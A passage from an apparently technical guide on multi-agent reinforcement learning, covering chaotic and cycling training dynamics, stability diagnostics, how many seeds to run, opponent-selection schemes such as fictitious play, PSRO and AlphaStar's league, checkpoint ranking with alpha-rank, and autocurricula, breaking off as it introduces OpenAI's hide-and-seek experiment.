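A simulated payoff table, like a graph of sink equilibria, includes only the candidate policies. If real agents discover a fourth way to forage, that policy may turn a fixed point into a cycle.

The equations also replace random experience with averages, as if each player watched a very large number of rounds between updates and so knew the others' exact probabilities. Real agents learn from limited samples, which can push them across the boundary between two outcomes. Many of the models have only one state, while agents in a real environment also change which situations they encounter. If the agents use neural networks, an update for one situation can change behaviour in others. A replay memory makes agents respond to older versions of their opponents, which the simple rules above don't model.

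It is therefore unclear how far the results on chaos carry over to large systems. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI models. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, published later that year, adds evidence only from a mathematical model. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that chaos is absent, because, as Galla and Farmer point out, chaos in many dimensions can be practically indistinguishable from noise.

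## Measuring stability across training runs

A simulation of a small game gives a forecast, but only measurements of the real agents can show whether they settle, cycle or drift. Developers usually watch the win rate and average reward during training, but neither reliably shows which of these is happening.

### Why the self-play win rate misleads

In a symmetric game without draws, an agent that plays a copy of itself wins half the time, whether its play is improving, cycling through the same policies, or getting worse. If two agents have separate networks, their win rates can move away from 50%, but they stay roughly flat when the agents adapt equally fast. Average reward has the same weakness, since players who cycle forever in matching pennies average 0 per round, as they would at equilibrium.

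In *Territory Paint Wars*, two agents with separate networks learned by PPO to claim tiles on a 10 by 10 grid. After 8,000 episodes, the tested agent won 73.5% of its games against a player that moves at random. After 12,000 episodes, it won only 21.6%, although its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout. The paper attributes the drop to each agent specialising in countering the other's current policy. A high win rate against the training partner is not reassuring either. In another run, with unscaled inputs, one agent won 97–100% of its recent self-play games at one stage but ended up winning only 12.6% against the random player.

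This is a small preprint by an independent researcher, and each of the two failures seems to come from a single run, so the preprint doesn't show how common such failures are. But one case is enough to show that a collapse can happen without showing up in the self-play curve.

A developer can detect such a collapse by testing every checkpoint against opponents that never change, such as a random player, a hand-written rule and a few frozen early checkpoints. Any change in the score comes from the agent or from luck in the test games. With 100 test games, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and with 500 games it is about 4.

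### What to record

Test scores show how well agents play, but two quite different policies can have the same score. To find out whether policies settle, a developer has to record the policies themselves. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat a training run as a dynamical system whose state is the parameters of all the agents together. If $\theta^i_h$ stands for agent $i$'s parameters after learning update $h$, then

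$$\theta^i_{h+1} = g^i(\theta^i_h, \text{data}_h) + \nu_h$$

The function $g^i$ is the agent's learning rule, the data depend on every agent's current policy, and $\nu_h$ is the noise from exploration, the environment and random sampling. The replicator equation averages this noise away, but Rudd-Jones and colleagues analyse runs that contain it.

Large networks have too many parameters to analyse directly, and different parameters can produce the same behaviour. It is more practical to choose a fixed set of situations and save each agent's action probabilities in them at regular intervals. The developer should also record the number of updates between saves, because some of the diagnostics below are rates per update.

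### Four diagnostics

All four diagnostics start by discarding the early part of the run, when the agents are still moving away from their starting point.

**Stationary distribution.** The developer looks at where the remaining states lie. A tight cluster suggests a fixed point, and a smeared ring suggests a cycle. Rudd-Jones and colleagues summarise the spread by the Frobenius norm of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm is best calculated separately for each run. Suppose that half of the runs of the corridor game settle on passing left and half on passing right. The pooled states then have a norm of 0.5, even though every run has settled. A single run in which both robots keep switching sides together has the same norm.

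To estimate the largest **Lyapunov exponent** $\lambda$, the developer pairs each saved state with the most similar state from a different part of the run, follows both forward, and measures the distance $d(z)$ between them after $z$ updates. The exponent is the slope of the average of $\ln d(z)$ against $z$. Rudd-Jones and colleagues take a negative value as a sign of convergence to a noisy fixed point, a value near zero as a sign of a cycle or neutral stability, and a positive value as evidence of chaos.

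A **recurrence plot** is a square grid with time on both axes and a dot wherever the states at two times are closer than some threshold. If the policies repeat every 500 updates, the dots form diagonal lines 500 updates apart. Scattered dots suggest noise or chaos. Rudd-Jones and colleagues choose the threshold so that a fixed share of all pairs, such as 8%, counts as close. The plot therefore can't show how large the movements are, and a run that varies by 0.001 can look like one that varies by 0.5.

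Let $C(r)$ be the share of pairs of states that are less than $r$ apart. For small $r$, $C(r)$ grows roughly as $r^{D_2}$, where $D_2$ is the **correlation dimension**. A fixed point has a dimension of about 0. On a loop, doubling $r$ doubles the number of neighbours, so $D_2 = 1$. A non-integer value above 1 suggests the fractal shape typical of chaos.

### Results in five environments

Rudd-Jones and colleagues applied these diagnostics to four two-player, one-state games and to Simple Spread, in which three agents must cover different landmarks without colliding. The algorithms included independent deep Q-learning. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over eight seeds.

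| Environment | Correlation dimension, $D_2$ | Largest exponent, $\lambda$ | Spread, $\lVert\Sigma\rVert_F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 1.154 ± 0.075 | 0.039 ± 0.002 | 2.351 ± 0.103 |
| Chicken | 0.760 ± 0.034 | about 0 | 0.118 ± 0.022 |
| Stag hunt | 0.628 ± 0.050 | about 0 | 0.553 ± 0.068 |
| Simple Spread | 0.441 ± 0.064 | about 0 | 0.956 ± 0.015 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.438 ± 0.042 | about 0 | 0.102 ± 0.041 |

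Matching pennies stands out, as theory would suggest, because it is the only zero-sum game of the five. The other rows are harder to interpret. Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret the prisoner's dilemma as a fixed point and Simple Spread as a cycle sustained by noise, although the two have almost the same correlation dimension and exponents near zero. They base this distinction partly on the larger spread in Simple Spread, but spreads are comparable only if the recorded quantities have the same scale. Two probabilities can't have a norm much above 0.5, so the 2.351 for matching pennies must come from parameters on another scale.

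Noise also makes the dimension depend on the distances at which it is measured. When two agents fluctuate around a fixed point, their states form a small cloud. The cloud looks like a filled area with dimension 2 at distances much smaller than its width, but at distances larger than its width, all pairs count as close and the dimension is 0. A value such as 0.44 may therefore partly reflect the range of distances the analyst chose.

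The action labels in the printed payoff table for the prisoner's dilemma experiment look reversed. Both players get 1 if they both choose "C" and 3 if they both choose "D", and "C" is the better choice whatever the other player does. In the usual version, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Someone who repeated the experiment with the printed labels would report that agents learn to cooperate when they have learned to defect.

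Stable policies can also be bad. A stuck run, like Niedziółka-Domański's in a similar landmark task, can look as stable as a successful one, so researchers need to read the diagnostics alongside scores against fixed opponents or, in a shared task, the reward.

### Chaos or a noisy cycle

Matching pennies looks chaotic by the written criteria, because its exponent is positive and its dimension is above 1 even at the lower end of the confidence interval. Rudd-Jones and colleagues nevertheless interpret it as cycling, and its recurrence plot supports that interpretation by showing the regularly spaced diagonals typical of periodic motion.

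Noise could explain the conflict. Suppose two similar states move apart only because of random noise, so that their distance grows as the square root of time. Between 1 and 30 updates, the logarithm of the distance rises by $\tfrac12 \ln 30 \approx 1.7$, an average slope of 0.059 per update. This is larger than the measured 0.039, even without chaos. Noise doesn't always have this effect, since the exponents in the other environments are near zero. But it may affect a cycle more, because nothing pulls the agents back to the same position along the loop.

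A more direct test uses the definition of the exponent. The developer copies a checkpoint, changes the copy's parameters by about a millionth, and continues both runs with the same random numbers. A single pair isn't enough, because the gap between the runs may jump when the tiny change alters a sampled action. If the gap grows exponentially on average over many pairs, the learning process itself is amplifying the difference.

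The behaviour also depends on the training settings. In matching pennies, Rudd-Jones and colleagues varied the discount factor and the final exploration rate, which is how often agents act at random late in training. With no exploration at the end, the agents converged to a fixed point. A small amount produced cycles, and larger amounts blurred those cycles. At a final rate of 40%, one recurrence plot showed what they describe as the beginnings of chaos, and another showed almost pure noise. The exponents stayed below 0.02 throughout this sweep, at most about half the value in the table.

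At the fixed point without exploration, the agent always plays the side of the coin with the higher estimated value, so its policy has the maximum exploitability of 1 unless the two estimates are exactly equal.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

If the exponent does measure chaos, it limits how long a forecast of the policies stays useful. An initial error $\delta_0$ grows to a tolerance $\Delta$ after

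$$h = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

updates. With $\lambda = 0.039$, an error of one millionth reaches one tenth after $\ln(100{,}000)/0.039 \approx 295$ updates. The confidence interval for $\lambda$ gives a range of about 281 to 311.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues define the exponent per learning update, so the unit needs checking before anyone uses this formula. If a developer saves the policies every 100 updates and finds a slope of 0.039 per save, the exponent is 0.00039 per update and the forecast lasts about 29,500 updates. The exponents that Sato and colleagues calculated for rock-paper-scissors are per unit of continuous time, so they can't be compared directly with 0.039.

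If matching pennies is a noisy cycle, the 295-update figure doesn't apply. The loop and the average policy remain predictable, but noise gradually makes the agents' position on the loop uncertain. Either way, a developer who ships the last checkpoint can't choose which policy to get just by training for longer.

### How many seeds are enough

A run can be stable and still end up somewhere different from the next one, so a developer also has to compare seeds. How many runs this takes depends on the claim. Suppose an outcome, such as a collapse, has probability $p$ in each independent run. The probability of never seeing it in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with zero occurrences at 95% confidence:

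$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs without the outcome | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A developer who has seen 20 good runs can't rule out that one run in eight goes wrong. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 good runs. These bounds cover only the exact settings used in the runs and only failures that the tests can detect.

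Small samples are even less informative about conventions. Two of the four AlphaZero networks that McGrath and colleagues compared preferred the Berlin defence, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from 7% to 93% across all seeds.

When the outcome is a score, a forecast for the next run is less certain than a forecast for the average run. In *Territory Paint Wars*, ten runs that also included random opponents had a mean win rate of 77.1% against the random player, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. The 95% interval is about 68% to 86% for the mean, but about 47% to the maximum of 100% for the next single run. More test games would hardly narrow the second interval, because most of the variation is between seeds, and chance in 100 games contributes a standard deviation of only about 4 points.

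### A study with 50 seeds per condition

Chance matters much less in some games. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) studies games in which a sender has private information, called its type, and chooses a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and then chooses an action. A standard example is a job applicant who can get a degree to show an employer that they are skilled. In a separating equilibrium each type sends a different signal, while in a pooling equilibrium all types send the same one.

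The study covered seven families of games with two types, two signals and two actions. It tested four algorithms, including PPO, from starting points near a chosen equilibrium and from random ones. Each of the 56 combinations of game family, algorithm and kind of starting point had 50 seeds. A run counted as converged if it ended within 0.01 of a target equilibrium.

In 47 of the 56 combinations, either all 50 seeds converged or none did. Eight of the nine exceptions were in the family with several pooling equilibria, the only one in which convergence depended on the seed for every algorithm. In that family, the three simpler algorithms converged in 48–56% of runs from nearby starts and 82–84% from random starts, compared with 88% and 98% for PPO. The ninth exception was PPO in a game with a single pooling equilibrium, where one of the 50 seeds failed. A study with 20 seeds would have had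 a 67% chance of missing a failure that happens in 2% of runs.

Theory explains part of this regularity. An equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by switching to any other choice. Sahitaj and colleagues proved that in finite signalling games, some standard learning rules converge to a strict separating equilibrium if they start close enough to it. In their experiments, every game in which nearly all runs converged had a strict equilibrium. In a family of games whose only equilibrium requires players to randomise, three of the four algorithms failed with every seed. The fourth, which takes an extra step in the direction the rewards are predicted to push next, always succeeded.

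Developers still need to train with multiple seeds despite these results. In games with several equilibria, a run counted as converged if it reached any of them, and its starting point determined which one. A developer might need only a few seeds to predict that such agents will converge, but many more to estimate how often they reach each equilibrium. The games are also tiny, and three of the algorithms used exact expected rewards, so their runs differed only in starting point.

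The length of the runs matters as much as their number. With four types instead of two, no run of the successful algorithm that began near the randomised equilibrium converged within 2,000 iterations. When Sahitaj and colleagues extended the limit to 12,000, all of them converged, but even the fastest took more than 6,000. A developer who stopped at 2,000 could have wrongly concluded from all 50 seeds that the algorithm does not converge.

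### When pairing seeds helps

Developers often want to know whether a change to the training set-up makes a difference. They can run the old and new versions with separate seeds, or pair them by running both versions with each seed. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance of the estimated difference for $n$ pairs:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n}$$

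Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of the two versions across seeds, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results on the same seed. With separate seeds, the last term is zero. If both versions have a standard deviation of 12.6 points and the developer uses ten seeds, pairing with $\rho = 0.9$ reduces the standard error of the difference from 5.6 points to 1.8.

Sharma tested this by adding the option of a universal basic income to a simulated economy where a government and 100 households all learn. Over 22 seeds, the correlations between the versions with and without this option ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When the government aimed for both high output and low inequality, the option reduced wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The paired 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent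 gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Without pairing, Sharma would have needed about 900 runs to get an interval as narrow as the paired one.

The correlations are probably high because the seed determines which of a few economic regimes the agents end up in, and the basic income changes the outcome only slightly within that regime. They come from a preprint about one simulator, so correlations may be much lower in other environments. Pairing doesn't make the estimate more precise if $\rho$ is zero, and makes it less precise if $\rho$ is negative.

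Chaotic learning can destroy the correlation, because the change under test is a disturbance that can grow until the two runs no longer resemble each other. The correlation can also be lost if the new version draws one extra random number, since every later draw may then differ. Using separate random number generators for the starting networks, the environment and each agent's exploration reduces this second problem. A developer can estimate $\rho$ from a few pairs of runs before committing to a design.

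*Territory Paint Wars* shows how an unpaired comparison can get the direction of an effect wrong. An agent trained without the final reward for winning beat the random player in 87.1% of games, 10 points more than the average of ten runs of the complete version. But with the same seed, the complete version reached 93.9%, 6.8 points more than the agent trained without the reward. One pair of runs isn't enough to tell whether the final reward helps, especially since the 93.9% comes from only 100 games.

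Pairing makes comparisons more precise but doesn't help find rare failures. Sharma's 44 runs include only 22 seeds for each version, so a failure that never occurred in one version could still have a rate of almost 13%.

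## Choosing the partners and opponents an agent trains with

A developer can't inspect self-generated data before training, but can influence it with a rule for choosing the learner's co-players. Each co-player's policy affects which situations the learner encounters and how its actions turn out.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) showed that several well-known training schemes differ only in how they weight a pool of policies, for example $K$ frozen copies and one policy that is still learning.

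| Scheme | Weight on each frozen copy | Weight on the policy still learning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning, including plain self-play | 0 | 1 |
| Iterated best response | 1 for the newest, 0 for the rest | 0 |
| Fictitious play | $1/K$ | 0 |
| Double oracle | Nash equilibrium among the copies | 0 |

### The latest copy

The scheme that takes the least compute uses a single opponent, a frozen copy of the agent. The developer trains the agent until it beats the copy, then freezes the winner and starts again. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first agent always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again, so the fourth agent is identical to the first even though each agent beats the one before it.

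The records of such a run can look like steady progress. If each generation wins 90% of its games against its predecessor, and the developer calculates Elo ratings from those matches alone, the rating rises by 382 points per generation. After 30 generations it is about 11,500 points higher, even though the agent plays the same move it played at the start.

*Diverse Auto-Curriculum is Critical for Successful Real-World Multiagent Learning Systems* (Yang, Luo et al., 2021) compares this to an agent chasing its own tail, and notes that neural networks make it worse because they forget old skills. But in a game without cycles, whatever beats the latest copy also beats all earlier ones, so it is fairly safe to predict that the agent will get stronger. To tell which case applies, a developer can play the newest checkpoint against much older ones. If it loses to one of them, the agent has forgotten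 something or is cycling.

### Past copies and fictitious play

The usual remedy is to save old copies and draw opponents from them at random, but keeping only a few copies may not be enough. Suppose the learner responds to the last two copies with equal weight. Against one rock player and one paper player, paper earns 0.5 on average, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the next copy plays paper too. The copies then cycle through two papers, two scissors and two rocks forever. This cycle takes twice as long as before, which makes it easier to miss.

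Fictitious play keeps every copy:

1. Save the starting policy.
2. Train a best response to opponents drawn with equal probability from all saved policies.
3. Save the result and go back to step 2.

If the first copy plays rock and later copies change move whenever two moves are equally good, the copies play rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times and so on. The best reply to the first $T$ copies earns exactly $1/T$ per game. After 300 copies, the average policy therefore has an exploitability of about 0.003, while the newest copy has an exploitability of 1. A developer who ships only the newest copy gets no benefit from the average policy's low exploitability, as with other guarantees about averages in two-player zero-sum games.

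The scheme also has the learner play many games against opponents it already beats almost every time. A developer can check whether the scheme is working by estimating the exploitability of the average policy, which should fall as the pool grows.

### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, choose the opponent weights by analysing the pool. Lanctot and colleagues based the method on the older double oracle algorithm, and replaced its exact best responses with policies trained by reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

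1. Play all combinations of saved policies against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Solve the table for a mixture of saved policies for each player, such as a Nash equilibrium.
3. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn from the others' mixtures.
4. Add the new policies to the pool and repeat until they no longer gain anything.

In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, this takes three rounds.

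| Saved policies | Equilibrium among them | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing gains |

In the second round, fictitious play would respond to an equal mixture of rock and paper and so add paper again, whereas PSRO trains against paper alone because paper beats rock.

The opponents' mixture is fixed within each round, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem. If no policy can gain against the final mixture, that mixture is an equilibrium of the full game and PSRO can stop. But reinforcement learning may fail to find a policy that gains even when one exists, and PSRO would then stop too early. A developer can check for this by training several more opponents against the final mixture with different seeds and settings.

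Filling in the payoff table takes a lot of computation. With 20 policies per player, the table has 400 entries for two players and 3.2 million for five. Each new policy may also have to relearn basic skills. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built a parallel version that trains a fixed number of levels at once and doesn't need the full table, although its policies respond to slightly outdated copies of one another. The amount of computation still seems to be a concern in 2026, judging by the titles of *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026).

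In a small poker game, PSRO and its parallel version at first reduced exploitability faster than a neural version of fictitious play, but they then levelled off and fictitious play ended up less exploitable. PSRO did better against fixed, weaker opponents, so the better scheme depends on whether the developer wants an agent that is hard to exploit or one that exploits others' mistakes. In the larger comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, PSRO was mostly uncompetitive on exploitability.

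The choice of training partners also affects how well agents do with partners they didn't train with. In a laser tag game, independently trained agents earned 34% less with partners from another seed than with their own on a small map, and 72% less on a larger one. Agents trained with the parallel version of PSRO earned 5.5% and 15% less, but with their own partners they scored about 7% lower than independently trained agents on each map.

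PSRO is less helpful for choosing between conventions. If two robots in a corridor start with "pass on the left", the best response is also to pass on the left, so the process stops immediately. The outcome is predictable, but neither robot has trained with one that passes on the right. Lanctot and colleagues warn that agents can overfit to one equilibrium in this way, and they reduce the problem by giving every saved policy at least a small probability of being the co-player.

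### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a more elaborate population. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, began by training networks to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games. They then trained twelve agents in a league, which also stored frozen copies. There were three kinds of agent:

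- **Main agents** are the ones that DeepMind wanted to use. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past members of the league. The other 15% went to past main agents they could no longer beat and to old exploiters, if there were any.
- **Main exploiters** looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league stored a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation network.
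- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

When main agents played past members, they faced harder opponents more often. Each opponent was sampled in proportion to $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the agent's win rate against it. With $p = 2$, three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time get about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games. Under uniform sampling, an agent could fail to learn to beat a rare but effective counter-strategy, because losing to it barely affects the average result against a large pool.

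The final agents placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. They played anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues say the test didn't measure how easily an opponent could exploit the agents over repeated games.

### What the AlphaStar experiments showed

The team compared ways of choosing opponents in a simplified setting with one map, one match-up and at most $10^{10}$ training steps. The last column gives the lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

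| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, uniformly | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Playing only against the current version produced almost the highest rating, but also the most forgetting. Adding past versions increased the rating by only 21 points but raised the lowest win rate by 25 percentage points. A developer who looked only at ratings would have seen little reason to keep the past versions.

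Adding exploiters improved the main agents further. The rating rose from 1,540 with main agents alone to 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds of exploiter. The formula that Vinyals and colleagues give for their internal ratings uses powers of $e$, whereas the chess formula uses powers of 10. If their formula also applies here, the total gain of 284 points means an expected score of about 67%, compared with 84% in chess.

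The comparison may also favour leagues with exploiters, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run. Each rating is based on 11,000 games, so luck in the matches has a negligible effect, but the ratings don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

Human data mattered much more to AlphaStar's performance than the league's composition. Agents trained without human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for agents that used it in every way the team had devised. AlphaStar is therefore not evidence that a well-designed population can find good strategies from scratch.

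A league's records can show whether it is working. In the full run, main exploiters became weaker over time, and the equilibrium among all saved players gave most of its weight to recent ones. If old players had regained weight, that would have suggested cycling or forgetting.

AlphaStar's league needed 384 of Google's specialised AI chips for 44 days. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to use the same method with a smaller league, which generated data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and consumed it at 1/30. To make each exploiter more useful, the later paper *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives exploiters specific goals and reports that they are much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's were.

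Opponents can also be chosen together with environments. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, which looks for opponent-environment pairs where the learner's return falls furthest short of the best possible. Choosing the two separately can miss the most useful pair, since an opponent that is easy to beat on most racetracks may be hard to beat on one with sharp turns.

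### Centralised training with decentralised execution

Developers can combine any of these schemes with a centralised critic. During training, the critic scores each agent's choices using the observations of all the agents. It is discarded after training.

To see why this helps, suppose an agent wins 90% of games against a weak hidden army and 10% against a strong one, and meets each half the time. A critic that can't see the army always predicts 50%, and the variance of the result around that prediction is 0.25. If the critic sees the army, it predicts 90% or 10%, and the variance falls to 0.09. The agent's training signal then contains less noise from which army it happened to meet.

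AlphaStar's critic received information about the opponent's side during training. In a separate test, agents trained with this information won 82% of games on average, compared with 22% for agents trained without it. Both groups trained against fixed opponents to avoid the effects of several agents learning at once, so the test shows that a better-informed critic speeds up learning, but not that it stabilises agents that adapt to one another.

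A critic that uses every agent's observations makes training less noisy, but it doesn't determine which strategy or convention the agents learn. The developer needs access to all of those observations, which rules out training with other companies' agents, and the critic's input grows with the number of agents. If the critic's prediction errors jump whenever the co-players change, the policies are learning from outdated estimates.

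### Freezing all agents but one

If the developer freezes all the other agents, the remaining one again has an ordinary single-agent problem. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner facing a frozen rock player will learn to play paper every time. This is easy to predict, but the learner will then lose every game to anyone who always plays scissors. If the developer next freezes the learner and trains the other player, and keeps alternating, the players will cycle endlessly, just as an agent does when it trains against its latest copy.

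Moonshot AI used freezing to train a large language model. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report, describes an orchestrator that splits a task into parts and creates sub-agents to work on them in parallel. The sub-agents were frozen checkpoints, and only the orchestrator learned. The report gives two reasons for this choice, training instability and the difficulty of assigning credit. Credit is hard to assign because a right or wrong final answer doesn't show how well each sub-agent did.

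Two failures were still possible. In "serial collapse", the orchestrator does everything itself. In "spurious parallelism", it creates many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly. The team added temporary rewards for creating sub-agents and for subtasks that they finished, and reduced both to zero during training. It also limited the number of critical steps, which counts only the slowest sub-agent at each stage $t$:

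$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_t \left( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \right)$$

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to launch three sub-agents and one to combine their results. If the sub-agents take 10, 12 and 40 steps, the total is 42 critical steps. If they split the same work into 20, 21 and 21 steps, the total is 23. Creating extra sub-agents doesn't lower the total unless the slowest one finishes sooner.

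The team reports that accuracy rose smoothly during training. On broad search tasks, the system was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its F1 score, which combines accuracy and completeness, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. These results show that training with frozen sub-agents can work, but they don't show that joint training would have been unstable, because the comparison was with a single agent.

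Even with frozen sub-agents, the orchestrator's environment changed when the team switched from small sub-agents to larger ones, but the developers chose when to switch. Freezing also prevents the sub-agents from learning to work better with the orchestrator. A developer who later replaces them has to test the orchestrator again, since a drop in its score would mean that it had adapted to the old ones.

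There is little public evidence on population training for large models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) surveyed industrial systems and found only one, Kimi K2.5, whose developers explicitly disclosed training its orchestrator by reinforcement learning. It also reports that outsiders can't reproduce the full details. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models in PSRO to generate policies that people can read.

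### Analysing a set of checkpoints

Any of these schemes produces many checkpoints, which the developer then has to compare. A payoff matrix records how each checkpoint does against every other. Suppose four checkpoints have these win rates for the row player.

| | A | B | C | D | Average against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10% | 90% | 100% | 67% |
| B | 90% | – | 10% | 60% | 53% |
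| C | 10% | 90% | – | 60% | 53% |
| D | 0% | 40% | 40% | – | 27% |

A has the best average, but only because it always beats the weakest checkpoint. A loses 90% of its games against B, B loses to C, and C loses to A. A single rating would rank A first and hide this cycle.

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) introduced alpha-rank, a scoring method that keeps the cycle visible. For a symmetric game, the method models a large population in which everyone uses the same checkpoint. Occasionally, one member switches to another checkpoint at random. The new checkpoint usually takes over the whole population if it does better than the current one, and usually dies out if it does worse. Each checkpoint's score is the share of time the population spends on it in the long run.

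In the example, B takes over a population of A players, C takes over from B, and A takes over from C. D can't take over from any of them. When selection is strong, A, B and C therefore score one third each, and D scores nearly zero. The first three checkpoints form a sink like those in the graphs that Hakim and colleagues use.

Strong selection also makes the method sensitive to close results. If B beats C in 53 of 100 test games, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the direction of the arrow between them is uncertain, and reversing it can change the whole ranking. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games, describes alpha-rank as practical to compute in general games, unlike rankings based on Nash equilibria. But *α^α-Rank* (2019) explains that when players have different roles, the calculation needs a state for every combination of checkpoints. Four roles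 with ten checkpoints each give 10,000 states, and the transition matrix has 100 million entries.

### How large a population has to be

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that how many opponents an agent needs depends on the shape of the game. They picture strategies arranged by strength from bottom to top, with the width at each level showing how many strategies beat one another in cycles. They suggest that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with few ways to play extremely badly, many different styles at medium strength, and few at the highest level.

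In a simplified version, the game has separate layers, and each strategy beats every strategy in the layers below it. Suppose rock, paper and scissors form one layer, and a stronger strategy sits above them. A population of only rock and paper can keep cycling, as in the earlier example with two saved copies. But if the population contains all three moves, none of them can beat it on average, so any newcomer that does must come from the layer above. A population as large as the largest layer guarantees progress if each new strategy has to beat every current member. An agent that starts in a high layer, for example by imitating people, may need fewer opponents.

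Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on samples of about 1,000 agents per game, most of them made by varying the depth and random seed of search programs. At each step, they replaced the oldest member of the population with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in all nine real games. Populations above a critical size, which differed between games, reached the best strategies in almost every case.

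*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in records of online chess games. Training on the resulting payoff tables converged with populations of at least 50, which matched the size of the largest groups of strategies in the data. But the account doesn't cover every game. In the artificial Disc game, no population was large enough to stop the cycling. In Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields, the number of strategies a player has to mix keeps growing with skill.

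A population also can't cover every way of playing badly, because the range of possible strategies is much wider than any sample. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Their proof uses unrealistic players, who identify themselves through their early moves and then win or resign according to a fixed table.

The theory therefore explains why a critical size exists better than it predicts that size for a new game. Czarnecki and colleagues say there is no simple way to find the width of the widest layer without searching the whole game tree, and anyone who could search the whole tree could solve the game directly. A developer can get a rough estimate from a payoff matrix by finding its Nash equilibrium, setting aside the checkpoints that the equilibrium uses, and repeating this with the rest. In the table above, the first group is A, B and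 C, and the second is D, so the largest group suggests keeping at least three opponents. New checkpoints may reveal larger groups, so the developer should also train with twice as many opponents and check whether the final agent still loses to earlier checkpoints.

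## Anticipating abilities the reward does not name

The choice of co-players also determines which problems an agent has to solve during training. Some of these problems require skills that aren't specified in the reward function, so a developer can't predict those skills from the reward alone.

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a one-player version of Go. The player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once a learner finds this, it has nothing left to learn. If a second player adds white stones, each player's stones obstruct the other's, and the game becomes hard enough to have occupied people for millennia.

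Leibo and colleagues call a change in how well a policy does compared with its alternatives a challenge. An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that the learners create for one another. It works like this:

1. One agent finds a strategy that beats the other's current policy.
2. The other agent's policy now earns less, so ordinary training pushes it towards something new.
3. It learns a counter-strategy, along with the movements needed to carry it out.
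4. The first agent's strategy now earns less, and the process repeats.

New abilities mostly come from the third step. For example, an agent that adopts the strategy of hiding behind something may first have to learn to drag a box into place.

An autocurriculum doesn't always produce anything new. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the same three challenges recur forever. Leibo and colleagues expect competing learners to approach a Nash equilibrium in games with few strategies. They expect a long run of innovations only in games with a huge number of strategies, such as Go.

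### The hide-and-seek experiment

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). One to three hiders play against one to three seekers among randomly placed walls, with three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab an object in front of them and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 steps, and the seekers can't move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

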